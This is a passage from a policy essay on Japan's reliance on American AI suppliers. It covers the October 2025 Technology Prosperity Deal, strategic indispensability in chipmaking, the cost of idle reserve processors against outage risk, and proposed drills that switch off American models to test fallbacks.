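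### The technology agreement with the United States

Japan's main formal arrangement for cooperation with the United States on AI is the Technology Prosperity Deal. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for science and AI, and Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, signed it in Tokyo on October 28, 2025. It covers AI, quantum technology, fusion, biotechnology, space and 6G. In the AI part, the two governments say they intend to promote exports at every layer, from hardware to applications, to work together on protecting sensitive technology, and to have their AI institutes cooperate on measurement and standards.

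The memorandum of cooperation records intentions and does not oblige either side to supply anything. It does not guarantee Japan a set number of processors, the right to use a particular model or notice before access is withdrawn. It probably makes a withdrawal less likely, since officials on both sides now have joint projects to protect. The cooperation between institutes could also help Japan test American models that it cannot inspect.

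On balance, though, the deal is likely to deepen Japan's dependence. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to export American AI in complete packages of processors, cloud services, models and applications. A Japanese hospital that bought such a package would get products that work well together, but would find it hard to replace any one of them. To reduce dependence, the Second AI Basic Plan takes roughly the opposite approach of managing several models and keeping the layers compatible with other suppliers' products.

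Japan could ask for more specific commitments, such as a year's notice before an American company stops serving a Japanese hospital or power grid. This would be more useful than another statement of friendship, because most users could test and install an alternative in that time. The United States would probably not agree to be bound by such a promise in a national emergency, but it might accept one for ordinary commercial disputes and product changes, which are much more common.

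The LDP's subcommittee wants Japan to use its position in chipmaking equipment and materials to gain influence, an approach known as strategic indispensability. The defence ministry sees buying new Japanese technology early as a way to increase both autonomy and indispensability. In December 2025, Japan was among the first countries to join Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains. Japan's role in chipmaking is an obvious reason it was invited.

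Indispensability helps prevent a cut-off by making Washington reluctant to impose one. It would not immediately restore a ministry's service after a cut-off, and it would do little to stop a private company from withdrawing for its own reasons. It also depends on the American government knowing which Japanese products its companies need, so Japan has an interest in mapping these supply chains in more detail and sharing some of the results.

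### How much autonomy is worth paying for?

Japan's digital minister has warned that the country could become an "AI colony". The phrase is exaggerated, since Japan chooses its suppliers and can regulate them, but it describes a real possibility. Japanese factories and hospitals could provide data that improves foreign models, pay to use those models, and have no say in the terms. A supplier could exploit this dependence by raising its prices, without cutting anybody off. Being able to leave a supplier is therefore useful at every contract renewal, not only in a crisis.

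There is also a strong case for relying on the alliance. American models are better than Japanese ones, and customers worldwide share the enormous cost of developing them. The United States has defended Japan for more than seventy years, and Japan already depends on it for fighter aircraft, satellite intelligence and nuclear deterrence. Someone who trusts the alliance with these might reasonably ask why AI needs a stricter standard. One answer is that a company, which is not a party to the alliance treaty, can decide to withdraw an AI service. Another is that a fallback costs far less for some AI services than for a nuclear deterrent.

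Whether idle reserve capacity is worth paying for depends on the service. Renting 400 processors all year at $2.50 an hour would cost about $8.8 million, or 1.4 billion yen. If AI saved each of the 180,000 civil servants an hour a week, and their time cost 4,000 yen an hour, a month without it would cost the government about 3 billion yen. On those assumptions, idle capacity would be worth its cost only if a month-long outage happened every two years or so, which is much more often than is likely. The sceptics are therefore right that idle reserves are not worth paying for to protect ordinary office work.

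The result changes if an outage could last two years, because the loss would then be about 70 billion yen and a yearly risk of 2 percent would justify the cost. It also changes if the government uses the processors every day instead of leaving them idle. They could handle simple translations and summaries, which do not need a frontier model, and be reserved for more important work if the government's American suppliers withdrew. The loss from a failed air-defence or hospital system would also include much more than staff time.

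The remaining objection is that weaker domestic models would slow adoption. This is a serious risk in Japan, where many people are still new to AI. A civil servant who gets a poor answer the first time may not try again. Others might paste official documents into better tools on their own phones, which would be less secure than using an approved American service. Requiring ministries to use Japanese models would therefore probably do more harm than good, except for secret data that cannot leave government machines.

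The government could use GENAI to avoid most of this harm. Staff could use whichever approved model works best, and the Digital Agency could switch off the American ones for a day every few months as a drill. Each drill would show which tasks failed, how many processors the fallback needed and which contracts had no exit clause. Ministries could then spend money on the services that proved hard to replace.
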